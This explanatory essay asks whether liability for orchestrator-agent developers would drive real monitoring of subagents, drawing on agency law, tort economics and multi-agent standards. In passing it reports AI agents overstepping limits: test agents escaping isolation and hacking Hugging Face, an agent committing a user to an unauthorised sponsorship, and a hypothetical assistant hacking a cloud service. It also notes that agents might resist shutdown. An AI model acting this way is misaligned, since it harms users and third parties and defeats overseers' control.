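# Would making orchestrating agents liable induce effective monitoring of subagents?

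## What are orchestrating agents and subagents, and what would liability be meant to achieve?

An orchestrating agent, or orchestrator, is an AI system that divides a job into parts and hands some of them to other AI agents, its subagents. Each agent is a large language model connected to software that lets it take actions such as reading files, running programs, sending messages and making payments. Sometimes one company builds the orchestrator and all its subagents, but when a subagent from elsewhere does damage, it can be hard to decide who should pay. The subagent's developer may be small, foreign or hard to identify. The orchestrator's developer is usually easier to find, and its software chose the subagent. In a blog post on agent liability, Anita Srinivasan lists one option for legislators as a presumption, rebuttable with evidence, that the orchestrator's developer bears primary responsibility.

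Such a rule could serve two purposes. It would compensate victims, though an insurance fund might do that as well, and it would give the orchestrator developer a reason to monitor its subagents and stop them before they do harm. Whether it achieves the second purpose depends on how companies respond to a new legal risk, and they can respond in ways that have little to do with taking care.

### How an orchestrator hands out work

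*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) proposes how delegation should work. The orchestrator first breaks the job into subtasks, and keeps breaking them down until it can verify the result of each. It then looks for agents with the right skills at an acceptable price. Before work starts, it sets the subagent's role, the resources the subagent may use, how often it must report, and how much freedom it has. A subagent with little freedom carries out a narrow specification, while one with a lot of freedom may split its own task and delegate the pieces, creating a delegation chain from A to B to C. This is a design to build towards, since existing systems, according to the paper, mostly run on simple rules of thumb.

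In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a subagent is a separate instance of the Claude model that starts with a fresh memory. The orchestrator writes its instructions. According to Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code*, each subagent can have different permissions, so one doing research might be able to read files but not change them. Anthropic's documentation states that the intermediate steps stay inside the subagent and only its final message reaches the orchestrator. The orchestrator then combines these messages into an answer, but Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* warns that important details are often lost after several handoffs.

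The language model often decides whether to delegate. Rombaut's *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) describes how the model in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, chooses when to start a subagent, what to assign it and when to collect the result. Models differ widely in how often they delegate. On one set of questions about large codebases, *SWE Atlas* (2026) reports that two Claude models started at least one subagent in 96 to 99% of trials, while two Gemini models with a comparable tool did so in about 1% or fewer. Models can also start subagents without handing over the main work. In the coding runs in *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol started between 4 and 20 subagents, but in 29 of 30 runs those subagents wrote none of the product's code. When an orchestrator developer buys its model from another company, that model therefore determines much of how the orchestrator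 delegates.

### An invoice, and the parties to it

Suppose a furniture maker uses an orchestrator to handle its bills, and a clerk asks it to process the week's invoices. The orchestrator has a subagent that another company built check the invoices, and gives it access to the supplier database. The subagent approves a forged invoice for $40,000, which the furniture maker pays. The subagent also sends the suppliers' bank details to an outside server.

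The clerk is the user, and the furniture maker is the deployer, the firm that uses the orchestrator in its business. The orchestrator developer built and offers the orchestrator, and the subagent developer built the invoice checker. A model provider supplies the model that one or both agents run on. Gabison and Xian (2025) observe in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* that companies selling agents mostly get their models from such providers or adapt open-source ones. One company can fill several of these roles, as Anthropic does with Claude Code.

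The two harms in the example differ in ways that matter for liability. The furniture maker loses the $40,000, and it could have settled who bears that risk in its contract with the orchestrator developer. The leak hurts the suppliers, who never agreed to anything with either developer. The leak is also harder for the orchestrator to detect. The subagent reports the approval in its final message, where the orchestrator could check it against a purchase order, but the leak happens inside the subagent's own process and may leave no trace in that message.

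### Copies, chosen suppliers and strangers

How much an orchestrator developer can know about a subagent depends on where the subagent came from. Three arrangements are worth keeping apart.

In the first, the subagents are copies of the orchestrator's own model, running inside the same product. If the furniture maker's orchestrator had checked the invoices this way, the orchestrator's developer would be answering for its own software, and a special rule about subagents would add little. Coding tools are the clearest case. In *Harness Engineering*, Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026) read the source code of eleven coding agents as of July 2026. These ranged from Aider, which has no subagents by design, to Claude Code, whose agents can be nested recursively.

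In the second arrangement, people choose outside suppliers in advance. For example, the orchestrator's developer or deployer picks an invoice-checking company, signs a contract and connects the two systems. This also happens in coding, where Barbaste and colleagues describe Omnigent, a Databricks product that coordinates eleven vendors' coding agents. Outside coding, the usual connector is Agent2Agent (A2A), an open standard that Google launched in April 2025 for passing tasks between agents. The Agentic AI Foundation, A2A's new host, reports in *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) that more than 150 organizations back the standard, and describes live uses between named partners. Huawei has made A2A the link between Celia, its phone assistant, and the agents inside apps, and Tencent's WeChat is integrating with such assistants so that users can start messages and calls through them.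 Backing a standard takes little effort, so the 150 organizations are weaker evidence than the two named cases.

A contract does not by itself let the orchestrator developer see what a supplier's agent is doing. *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* (2026) explains that A2A is opaque by design, meaning agents can exchange tasks and results without sharing their internals. This opacity protects the supplier's trade secrets and is one reason companies find the standard attractive. But an orchestrator developer that wanted to look inside the invoice checker would have to bargain for access.

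In the third arrangement, the orchestrator picks unfamiliar subagents while the task is running. *We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026) traces the steps under A2A. The orchestrator starts with one or more web addresses, which may come from the user or a registry. From each it fetches an "agent card", a file in which the subagent's publisher describes its skills. The orchestrator's language model reads the description and decides whether to use the subagent, with no human review. The subagent then does the task and returns the result. The publisher may sign the card cryptographically, but a signature only shows who issued the card, not whether the subagent is good at the task.

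Very few such unfamiliar agents can be found on the open web. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues probed 36.1 million internet domains and found 310 valid agent cards. Their search would have missed agents in private registries, so the count is weak evidence about business networks. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, studied ERC-8004, a public blockchain registry where anyone can list an agent. By mid-May 2026 it held more than 170,000 registrations on three blockchains, but only 3%, 4% and 15% of the registrations on each had a valid file and a working address. The registry's ratings were also unreliable, because 59% to 91% of reviewers showed signs of being coordinated fake accounts.

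By August the count had reached 386,665 identities across 26 blockchains, according to *The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026). The paper also reports 11.64 million automated payments over 30 days on one blockchain, worth a total of $639,049, or about five and a half cents each. Payments that small suit single data requests and don't suggest that firms are giving strangers control of their accounts.

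Business surveys show the overall trend but don't separate the three arrangements. The consulting firm KPMG found in the third quarter of 2026 that 25% of organizations were developing or deploying multi-agent systems, up from 6% in each of the two previous quarters. But for the second quarter, CFO Dive reported a KPMG figure of 18% for organizations orchestrating several agents across workflows, so the level depends heavily on the question asked. Forrester's *The State Of Agentic AI In 2026* (2026) finds that multi-agent systems are rare at scale. Most likely, copies are already routine in coding tools, chosen suppliers are in limited use, and strangers are mostly still a prospect. A liability rule passed now would first affect arrangements with chosen suppliers, and would influence whether a market in strangers ever forms.

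### Five kinds of liability

Under negligence, a party is liable when its failure to take reasonable care causes harm. The orchestrator developer would owe damages for the forged invoice if it did not vet or supervise the checker as a reasonable developer would have.

Strict liability applies whether or not the party took care. A developer that had vetted the invoice checker thoroughly would pay all the same.

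Vicarious liability is strict liability for a wrong committed by someone acting for the liable party, as when an employer is liable for an employee's wrong. It does not ordinarily cover independent contractors. Gabison and Xian note that courts distinguish employees from contractors by looking at the contract and at how much control the hirer exercised.

Gatekeeper liability holds a third party responsible for a wrong it could have prevented by withholding its service or cooperation. The orchestrator's developer is in that position whenever its software selects which subagents get work. The invoice checker, for example, could not have acted if the orchestrator had not given it the job.

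Joint and several liability lets a victim collect the full damages from any one of several liable parties. That party must then try to recover the others' shares from them. If the subagent developer is bankrupt, the orchestrator developer ends up paying the subagent developer's share as well as its own.

A legislature could combine these rules. It could make gatekeepers strictly liable or excuse those who were careful, and add joint and several liability in either case. The usual economic argument, which Gabison and Xian apply to AI providers, is that liability should fall on whoever can avoid the accident most cheaply. For the forged invoice, that may well be the orchestrator developer, whose software can compare the approval with the purchase order before any payment is made. For the leak, it is more likely the subagent developer. Liability for the orchestrator developer would then have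 to work indirectly, through its choice of supplier and the terms it demands.

### What the liable company might do

Liability would be meant to make the orchestrator's developer monitor subagents effectively, which means watching and correcting them in ways that reduce expected harm by more than the monitoring costs. The developer might check each approval against the purchase order, block the checker from contacting outside servers, and drop a supplier whose error rate rises.

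The orchestrator developer might instead settle for paper compliance, meaning checks that help it defend itself in court but do little to reduce harm. For example, the invoice-checking company could fill in a security questionnaire and the developer could file it without anyone looking at the invoices.

Defensive exclusion means refusing a partner to avoid liability, even though its work is worth more to society than the harm it risks. Refusing a subagent that leaks bank details, by contrast, is just good monitoring. Experiments by Guirao Aguilera and colleagues, in which several language models judged the 310 agent cards, suggest how automated screening can blur the two. Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged all 28 cards that human reviewers distrusted, but also 45.7% of the harmless ones. GPT-5.5 flagged 89.3% of the distrusted cards and only 5.0% of the harmless ones. A developer that pays for every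 bad subagent it admits, and loses almost nothing by refusing a good one, has reason to prefer Haiku's screening.

The last possibility is avoidance, in which the company restructures ownership, contracts or location so that no one who can pay is liable. The orchestrator developer could put its agent-selection service in a subsidiary with no assets, or rewrite its terms so that the furniture maker formally selects every subagent.

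| Response | Harm per delegated task | Outside subagents | Who bears the remaining losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective monitoring | Falls, by more than the monitoring costs | Careful ones keep their work | The orchestrator developer |
| Paper compliance | Barely changes | Keep their work once they supply documents | Victims, if the court accepts the documents |
| Defensive exclusion | May fall | Careful ones lose work along with careless ones | The developer, while customers lose the useful work |
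| Avoidance | Does not fall | Keep their work under a different contract or company | Victims, or a company that cannot pay |

A fall in total harm is poor evidence of effective monitoring on its own, because excluding partners can also reduce harm. A better test is to compare the partners the company turned away with those it kept. If their records were about equally good, the company was protecting itself. To distinguish monitoring from paperwork, an auditor can slip forged invoices in among the real ones and count how many are stopped, since questionnaires on file cannot affect that count. Evidence that companies are avoiding liability appears in company registers, contract terms and unpaid judgments.

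Incident counts can mislead because a company that starts watching its subagents will discover leaks it used to miss, so recorded harm can rise while actual harm falls. Exclusion of unfamiliar subagents, by contrast, can go unnoticed. Only 310 public agent cards could be found, so there are hardly any such subagents to expel. A harsh rule would instead keep the market small, and that is hard to distinguish from a market that was never going to grow.

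## Who is liable today when a subagent causes harm?

Courts had rules for subagents long before software could delegate, because people who act for others have always delegated some of the work. In the United States, people usually refer to the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third)* (2006), a summary of court-made law that judges often follow although it does not bind them. Section 3.15 defines a subagent as a person whom an agent appoints to do work the agent has agreed to do for a principal, the person the agent represents. The appointing agent is responsible to the principal for what the subagent does.

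### Human agents and their subagents

Suppose the furniture maker had given its invoices to a human bookkeeper, who passed them to a freelance checker. The furniture maker is the principal, the bookkeeper is the agent and the checker is the subagent. If the checker carelessly approves the forged invoice, the bookkeeper is liable to the furniture maker for the $40,000, even though the checker made the mistake. The checker also owes duties directly to the furniture maker, including a duty not to use its confidential information for anyone else's purposes.

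The bookkeeper needs authority to appoint a subagent. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) describes two situations in which agents typically have it. In the first, the principal has said or done something from which the agent reasonably concludes that the principal consents. In the second, an emergency requires someone to act to protect the principal's interests, and the agent cannot reach the principal. Otherwise, the agent is supposed to do the work itself.

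AI orchestrators delegate much more freely than this. The model in OpenAI's Codex CLI, for example, decides during a task whether to start a subagent, a choice the user may never have considered. Whether that user has consented depends on how broadly one interprets a general instruction. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) discusses a man who asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Overnight, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He had authorized it to arrange access, but not to commit him to a payment of that size. The organizers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

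The suppliers whose bank details leak are in a weaker position than the furniture maker, because the bookkeeper never undertook to do anything for them. Section 3.15 makes the bookkeeper responsible only to the principal. Under section 2351 of the California Civil Code, an agent who lawfully appoints a subagent is not responsible to third persons for the subagent's acts. The suppliers could sue the checker, but to recover from anyone else, they would have to show that the other party was also careless or was vicariously liable for the checker.

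An employer is vicariously liable for torts (civil wrongs such as negligence or fraud) that employees commit within the scope of their employment. Under the Restatement, an agent is an employee if the principal controls, or has the right to control, the manner and means of the work. An independent contractor sells a result and decides how to produce it, so the hirer usually has little chance to prevent a careless act. The contractor also runs its own business and can insure against its own mistakes. For these reasons, the hirer is usually not vicariously liable for a contractor's torts, but it can still be liable for its own negligence, such as choosing a plainly unfit contractor.

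Under this test, an outside subagent looks like a contractor, because the orchestrator specifies the task and gets back a result but, under the A2A standard, cannot see the steps in between. A copy of the orchestrator's own model looks more like an employee, since the orchestrator's developer controls the product in which the copy runs and can limit what the copy may do. Awkwardly, a developer that supervises an outside subagent closely strengthens the case for holding the developer liable, because it is taking control of the manner and means of the subagent's work.

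### Why software fits these rules badly

Legally, an agent must be a person. Kolt notes that the Restatement limits the role to individuals, organizations, governments and other entities that can hold rights and incur obligations. Neither the orchestrator nor the invoice checker qualifies, so neither can owe the furniture maker a duty or pay it damages.

Courts can avoid this problem by treating the company behind the software as the agent. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz describes *Mobley v. Workday*, in which a federal court in California let discrimination claims proceed against Workday, whose AI tools screen job applicants, on the theory that it had acted as the agent of the employers using its tools. If a court similarly treated the orchestrator's developer as the furniture maker's agent, and the checker's developer as a subagent, section 3.15 would make the orchestrator's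 developer responsible to the furniture maker for the forged invoice.

That would go well beyond *Mobley*, which concerned discrimination law and one vendor. Under agency law, an agent must agree to act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and a software company can reply that it only sold a tool. *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) summarizes Christina Lee's work, which argues that AI developers fall outside the existing categories of agency law. She calls them "shadow principals" because they influence an agent that is supposed to be working for someone else.

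The company that deploys an AI system, which in the invoice example is the furniture maker, has a harder time denying liability. Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz also describe a Canadian case in which an airline claimed that its chatbot was a separate legal entity. The tribunal rejected the argument and held the airline liable for what the chatbot had told a customer about bereavement fares.

Vicarious liability also normally requires the agent to have committed a wrong. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), sees little difficulty in meeting this requirement when an AI agent does something that would be an intentional tort if a person did it, such as hiring a hitman. Negligence is harder to establish, because a model may produce an answer without any deliberation that a court could judge reasonable or unreasonable.

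A court could instead ask whether the invoice checker approves more forgeries than competent bookkeepers do. Ramakrishnan objects that once most bookkeepers use the same checker, the comparison measures the software against itself. General-purpose agents also have no obvious peers. A court would have to decide whether to compare an agent with models of the same design, models doing the same job, or whole multi-agent systems, and Ramakrishnan sees no principled way to choose. This problem is greater for the orchestrator than for the invoice checker, which does one job that people also do.

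Delegation makes it even stranger to ask whether a model was negligent. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that wrongly tells a user that a mushroom is edible because its developer connected it to an unreliable database. To decide whether the model was negligent, a court would have to ask whether it should have trusted the database, when it would be more sensible to ask whether the developer should have supplied it. The same problem arises when an orchestrator accepts a subagent's approval. A court could spend its time on whether the orchestrator was right to trust the subagent, even though the developer's vetting and safeguards are what matter.

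Ramakrishnan also worries about incentives. A developer might train its model to refuse suspicious requests, or verify users' identities with separate software and human staff. If the developer is liable for its model's negligence, it has some reason to prefer training the model, even where identity checks would prevent as much harm or more. Much subagent monitoring would also happen outside the model, for example in software that blocks the invoice checker from contacting unknown servers.

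Ramakrishnan would therefore rely mainly on the developer's own negligence. But traditional negligence law imposes no general duty to avoid causing purely financial loss. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), a lender lost money by relying on an audit report that accountants had carelessly prepared. The court denied the lender's negligence claim because the lender had no contract or other special relationship with the accountants. The suppliers would face the same obstacle if a thief used their leaked details to take their money. Ramakrishnan concedes that vicarious liability works better where an AI agent's conduct amounts to fraud, but would prefer to extend the duty of care to such cases.

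### When the agents belong to different companies

Srinivasan identifies gaps in three doctrines when agents from several companies work together. The component parts doctrine divides responsibility between the maker of a part and the company that assembles the finished product, and it assumes that someone chose the parts in advance. When an orchestrator picks the invoice checker during a task, the orchestrator's developer never specified that part, and a court would have to decide whether the developer counts as the assembler.

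An employer's vicarious liability, traditionally called respondeat superior, requires a principal who authorized the agent's actions. If the orchestrator hands the invoices to one company's agent, which calls on another company's agent, no human has approved that combination. The law on joint wrongdoers could in theory hold all three companies liable. But the suppliers would need to show what each company contributed to the leak, and most multi-agent systems do not record what passes between the agents.

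The problems with assembly and authorization arise mainly with subagents that no person chose beforehand. If the developer or the furniture maker chose the invoice checker in advance and signed a contract with its maker, a person did select the part and approve the delegation. Missing records are a problem for victims in both cases.

They matter much less when one company runs all the agents. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an environment meant to be isolated and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A later investigation by the evaluation group METR found that about 700 agents carried out the attack, the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) reports. Once OpenAI had identified the agents as its own, Hugging Face had only one company to pursue, whichever agent had done the damage.

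### The invoice under the rules of December 2026

California's AB 316, which took effect on January 1, 2026, bars anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing in defense that the AI autonomously caused the harm, according to Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz. The orchestrator developer could not tell the furniture maker that nobody was to blame because the agents had acted on their own.

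That does not make the developer liable. The furniture maker would still need grounds for a claim, such as negligence or breach of contract, and the developer could still argue that the company that built the checker was at fault. Srinivasan points out that the statute does not specify which of several companies loses the defense. The word "used" could well cover an orchestrator developer whose software called the checker, but a developer without that defense may have others. Yao likewise concludes that the law rejects autonomy as an excuse but does not divide responsibility among those involved. In the case of the leak, the suppliers face the same difficulties over financial loss as they did before AB 316.

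Singapore has no special rule for AI agents. *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026) looks closely at how a negligence claim might go. It reports the discussions of a working group convened between March and May by a government agency, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). A majority of the group's more than 20 members, who included people from OpenAI, Google and Meta, thought existing common law, mainly contract and negligence, could deal with many cases. The paper makes no policy recommendations.

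The group tested the law on a hypothetical case. A woman asks an AI assistant to sign her up for a popular class at midnight. Her details are on a cloud service that is down for maintenance, so the assistant hacks into it, causing further downtime and exposing other customers' files. The members generally agreed that harm to outsiders was foreseeable. They were less sure that the assistant's maker owed those outsiders a duty of care, since that could amount to owing one to everyone. They also considered the possibility that the hack happened even though everyone involved had taken reasonable care.

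Unusual behavior by an agent does not automatically defeat a claim. Negligence requires the type of harm to be foreseeable, but usually not the way it happens. Financial loss is an obvious risk of automating payments, even if nobody could have predicted how the invoice checker would go wrong. Some members went further and suggested that anyone who builds or uses AI agents knows they behave unpredictably, and might be taken to have accepted the risk.

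An annex to the IMDA paper lists mistakes that the provider of an orchestration system might make, such as selecting the wrong tool or granting wider access to data than intended. The suppliers' best argument would be that the orchestrator made the second mistake when it gave the checker the supplier database, because the checker needed only a few purchase orders. So under Singapore law the orchestrator developer might be liable for the leak, if the court first accepted that the developer owed the suppliers a duty. The developer's liability for the $40,000 would depend largely on its contract with the furniture maker.

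The European Union's new Product Liability Directive sets stricter rules for software, including AI systems, put on the market or into service after December 9, 2026. Member states apply the directive through national law. Claimants must show that a product was defective and that the defect caused their damage, but they need not prove carelessness. The directive covers individuals for death, injury, property damage, and the loss of data they do not use professionally, but not for purely financial loss or a breach of privacy on its own.

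The orchestrator developer would therefore owe nothing under the directive in the invoice example, because the furniture maker is a company that lost money, and the leak exposed the suppliers' bank details without destroying them. If a subagent of a household assistant had deleted a family's photographs, the family could have a claim. The assistant's manufacturer would be an obvious defendant, because the directive covers products made defective by components that the manufacturer integrated or allowed others to connect. This rule partly fills Srinivasan's gap on component parts. Courts have not yet decided whether a manufacturer "allows" a connection when its software picks an unfamiliar subagent during a task.

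The EU also considered making negligence easier to prove. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have let courts presume in some cases that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's harmful output. The orchestrator developer would still have been liable only if it was at fault, but the suppliers might have found it easier to establish the link between that fault and the leak. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, so the suppliers now have to rely on national negligence law, which varies by country.

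Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act (S. 5051), introduced in the US Senate on July 21, 2026, directly addresses delegation between agents. Davis Wright Tremaine described it soon afterward as pending before the Senate Commerce Committee. The bill will lapse if it has not passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027.

The June version of the *AI AGENT Act Discussion Draft* (Warner, 2026) would stop a user's agent from passing its authority to another company's AI without the user's express, specific and revocable permission. The second AI would then owe the user the same duties as the first, including duties to protect the user's data and act with ordinary care. Companies could not remove these duties by contract. They would have to take reasonable measures to make sure their agents complied, and the Federal Trade Commission could act against a company whose agents showed a pattern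 of violations.

The bill would probably not help anyone in the invoice example, because it covers agents that act for users on online platforms with more than 50 million US customers, and the furniture maker's agents were working on its own records. Even where the bill applied, it would not divide losses among consumers, sellers, platforms and agent providers when an agent acts without authorization, as Davis Wright Tremaine note.

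### What contracts do with the risk

Because statutes settle so little, the furniture maker's claim for the $40,000 would depend mostly on the contract it signed. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz expects many of the first important disputes over AI agents to be between businesses and their AI vendors. A customer can ask for an indemnity, a promise that the vendor will cover its losses if the agent does something unauthorized. Vendors try to disclaim liability, cap damages and require a human to oversee the agent's work.

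If the orchestrator developer's terms capped damages at one year's fees and the furniture maker paid $6,000 a year, it would recover at most $6,000 and bear the other $34,000 itself. If the terms also required the clerk to approve each payment and the clerk had not, the furniture maker might recover nothing.

The IMDA working group was concerned that each company along the supply chain could disclaim responsibility until only the user was left. In its hypothetical case, the assistant's terms state that the agent may sometimes act unexpectedly and that users remain responsible for its actions. Singapore and some other jurisdictions limit such disclaimers by statute. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz adds that courts may be skeptical of a disclaimer from a company that designed or controlled the agent.

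The orchestrator developer can also protect itself through its contract with the company that built the invoice checker. Davis Wright Tremaine advises businesses to make sure that contracts with agent suppliers cover security, logging, notice of incidents and liability. A developer can negotiate those terms with a supplier it has chosen in advance, but not with one its software finds during a task.

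Because the suppliers signed neither contract, they generally cannot enforce the companies' promises to each other, but the disclaimers do not bind them either. If a court did hold the orchestrator developer liable for the leak, it could recover the cost through an indemnity from the checker's developer, provided the checker's developer had the money to pay.

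## Why would liability make a company monitor, and when would it do the opposite?

The economics of liability for other people's wrongs also starts with whether the company that did the damage can pay. Alan Sykes, Lewis Kornhauser and Steven Shavell worked out the standard theory in the 1980s, and Kraakman's *Vicarious and Corporate Civil Liability* (1998) surveys it. In the theory's terms, the orchestrator developer is the principal and the subagent developer is the agent.

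To illustrate the theory with invented numbers, suppose that each time the furniture maker's orchestrator sends a batch of invoices to the outside checker, there is a 1% chance that the checker leaks the suppliers' bank details and costs them $100,000. The expected harm is $1,000 per job. For $200 a job, the orchestrator developer could monitor the checker and cut the chance of a leak to 0.5%. Monitoring would prevent $500 of expected harm for $200, so society would be $300 better off. Suppose also that the law lets the suppliers recover their loss and, at first, that they can always prove who caused it.

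### When the wrongdoer cannot pay

If the checker's developer is liable and has plenty of money, it expects to pay $1,000 a job without monitoring and $500 with it. It would pay the orchestrator developer up to $500 to monitor, and the orchestrator developer would accept anything above $200. If the orchestrator developer were liable instead, it would monitor to reduce its own expected liability by $500. The checker gets monitored either way, and the price the two companies agree on determines who bears the cost. Kornhauser and Sykes concluded that vicarious liability changes little when both parties can pay and bargaining costs little.

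Now suppose that the checker's developer has only $5,000. It is judgment-proof, meaning it cannot pay the damages it may owe. A leak can cost it at most $5,000, or $50 per job on average. Monitoring would save it $25 of that but cost $200, so it will not monitor. The orchestrator developer has no reason to pay for monitoring either, because it owes nothing. If the orchestrator developer is made liable, it will monitor, because its average cost per job will be $700 with monitoring and $1,000 without.

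This is the main economic argument for vicarious liability. It gets stronger the more the possible damages exceed the agent's assets and the better the principal can control the agent. Shavell added that a principal may know more about the risks than its agents do, and may judge their conduct more accurately than a court would. Kornhauser pointed to cases with many agents, where a victim knows that one of them did the damage but not which. The suppliers could easily be in that position if their details leaked from the furniture maker's system and they couldn't tell which of five subagents leaked them. If the orchestrator developer is liable for all five, the suppliers don't need to identify the one that caused the leak.

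The argument depends on the principal being richer than the agent and able to observe how carefully it works. Both are usually true of employers but may not be true of orchestrators. Shavell saw no reason to presume either one outside large companies and their employees. A start-up's orchestrator might well hire an agent built by a technology giant. Sykes warned that making a principal liable when it cannot monitor the agent may even reduce safety, because it can lower the damages the agent expects to pay. If the suppliers collect from the start-up and never sue the giant, the giant has less reason to fix the leak, even though it could have done so, unless the start-up can recover the money under its contract.

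Liability can still be useful when the principal can't monitor at all. A developer that pays for leaks counts them as a cost of delegating, like computing power, and delegates less when the cost exceeds the benefit. Economists call this the effect on activity levels, as distinct from the effect on care. The result is higher prices, fewer risky jobs, and possibly the loss of some subagents that were worth using.

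### An incentive for the company

An objection from Kolt seems to threaten this whole approach. Penalties work on people because people care about money and freedom, but an AI agent by default does not, so a fine gives it no reason to behave. Programming it to care could make matters worse, because an agent with its own financial interests would have conflicts with its user, and one that valued its freedom might resist being shut down. Penalties also won't make an agent more competent, and Kolt argues that AI agents often do harm through incompetence, whereas human agents more often do it through disloyalty.

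All of this is true of the software, but the company would bear the liability. Kolt himself expects liability to make the companies that develop and operate agents more cautious. The orchestrator developer can restrict the checker's access to the supplier database whether or not penalties can deter the checker. Herbosch (2025) argues in *Liability for AI Agents* that AI agents largely resemble traditional products, and the law has long held manufacturers liable for machines that no penalty could deter.

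The objection does show that the incentive has to reach subagents in a different way. An employer passes its liability on to employees through pay, promotion and dismissal. A. Mitchell Polinsky and Shavell noted that this has limits, because an employee who causes an enormous loss has little to lose beyond a job and some savings. They suggested that criminal penalties for employees might also be needed. An orchestrator developer can do more than an employer when the subagent is its own software, since it can rewrite the instructions, narrow the permissions or replace the model. It cannot do that to an outside subagent, so it has to influence the subagent's developer, which does care about money, although a judgment-proof developer may care mostly about losing future work.

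The incentive also has to reach managers inside the orchestrator developer. Arlen and Kraakman (1997), in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, assume that companies maximize profits, but acknowledge that managers of publicly held companies bear much of the burden of monitoring while not personally paying the damages. They expect this to make every liability rule less effective without changing which rule is best.

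### Is the orchestrator developer a good gatekeeper?

The theory of vicarious liability was developed for employers. An orchestrator developer that hires outside subagents is more like the parties Kraakman described in *Gatekeepers* (1986), such as accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud. He set four conditions for making such a party liable, and orchestrator developers meet some of them better than others.

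Gatekeeper liability is meant for serious wrongs that workable penalties on the wrongdoer cannot deter. Harms caused by unfamiliar subagents fit this description well, since the developers may be anonymous, abroad or unable to pay. Harms caused by an established supplier with a signed contract usually do not, because victims can find the supplier and it can pay. The case for gatekeeper liability is therefore strongest in the open market for subagents, which hardly exists yet, and weaker in the supplier relationships that businesses are forming now.

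A liability rule is also unnecessary if the gatekeeper already has good private reasons to act. A customer that loses $40,000 to a forged invoice will complain, demand a refund and perhaps leave, so the orchestrator developer has some reason to catch forgeries without any special rule. The leak is different because the suppliers are not the developer's customers. Herbosch contrasts a driver who chooses an autonomous car with a hospital patient who does not know that AI is being used, and the suppliers are like the patient. Even when customers are harmed, market pressure works much like strict liability, as Arlen and Kraakman point out. It punishes a company for the harms that come to light, which gives the company little reason to look for hidden ones.

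A gatekeeper must be able to stop the wrong reliably, even if the wrongdoer would rather go elsewhere. An orchestrator's developer can stop a subagent from doing damage through that orchestrator by denying it tasks and data. But a careless checker that one orchestrator turns away can look for work from another, or the furniture maker can connect to the checker directly. Liability will prevent more harm if a few large developers handle most of the delegated work, and less if some orchestrators have no solvent company behind them.

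Kraakman's last condition is that a legal rule can get the gatekeeper to detect the wrong at reasonable cost. The forged invoice easily meets this condition, but the leak may not, because the company may have no means of detecting it, whatever the rule.

Meeting these conditions would not be enough to justify gatekeeper liability. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017) argues that because this liability supplements the direct liability of wrongdoers and their companies, it is justified only if the combination deters wrongdoing at lower cost than other arrangements would. For orchestrators, a legislature would have to compare it with alternatives such as requiring subagent developers to carry insurance.

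### How monitoring can increase what a company pays

The example has so far assumed that the suppliers can always prove who caused the leak, but stolen bank details may surface months later with nothing to show where they came from. Suppose the suppliers can trace a leak to the checker and the orchestrator that hired it only 30% of the time without monitoring, but 90% of the time with it, because monitoring produces logs that a court can order the orchestrator developer to hand over.

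Under strict liability, a developer that does not monitor faces a 1% chance of a leak, a 30% chance that someone traces the leak to it, and damages of $100,000, so its expected liability is $300 per job. Monitoring cuts the chance of a leak to 0.5% but raises the chance of tracing it to 90%, so expected liability rises to $450, and the $200 cost of monitoring brings the total to $650. The developer therefore saves $350 per job by not monitoring, but society loses $300, because monitoring would have prevented $500 of expected harm for $200.

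Monitoring would leave this company worse off even if it were free, because its expected liability would be $450 instead of $300. Higher damages would not help. If a court doubled them to $200,000, the company would pay $600 without monitoring and $1,100 with it, so it would have even more reason not to monitor. Monitoring reduces a company's expected liability only if it cuts the chance of harm by a larger factor than it raises the chance of attribution. Here, it halves the chance of harm but triples the chance of attribution.

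Jennifer Arlen identified this perverse effect of strict liability in 1994, in work on corporate crime. Arlen and Kraakman illustrate it with a firm where five employees commit an offense if nobody monitors them, and the authorities detect each offense with a probability of one in five. With monitoring, only three employees offend, but the probability of detection rises to one in two. If the fine for each detected offense is F, monitoring raises the firm's expected fines from F to 1.5F, and the firm must also pay for the monitoring. They have in mind a securities firm deciding whether to record its brokers' phone calls, and they cite Princeton Newport, a trading firm whose documents and taped calls gave the US government evidence of its alleged wrongdoing.

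A company might hope to monitor and keep the results secret, but Arlen and Kraakman doubt that it could count on this, since prosecutors can subpoena records and employees can report what they know, sometimes for a reward. In the invoice example, even secrecy would not make monitoring worthwhile. If the chance of attribution stayed at 30%, monitoring would cost $200 but reduce expected liability by only $150, from $300 to $150. Strict liability fails here both because the company pays for only a fraction of the harm and because monitoring increases that fraction.

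Software agents could make the evidence problem worse. Kolt notes that AI agents, unlike human ones, can be designed to record their activities automatically and in detail. Those records would help anyone trying to supervise the agents, but they would also help anyone suing the company that kept them. Where liability depends on control, close supervision could supply both the legal ground for a claim and the proof. Kolt warns that companies could escape such a rule by failing to control their agents.

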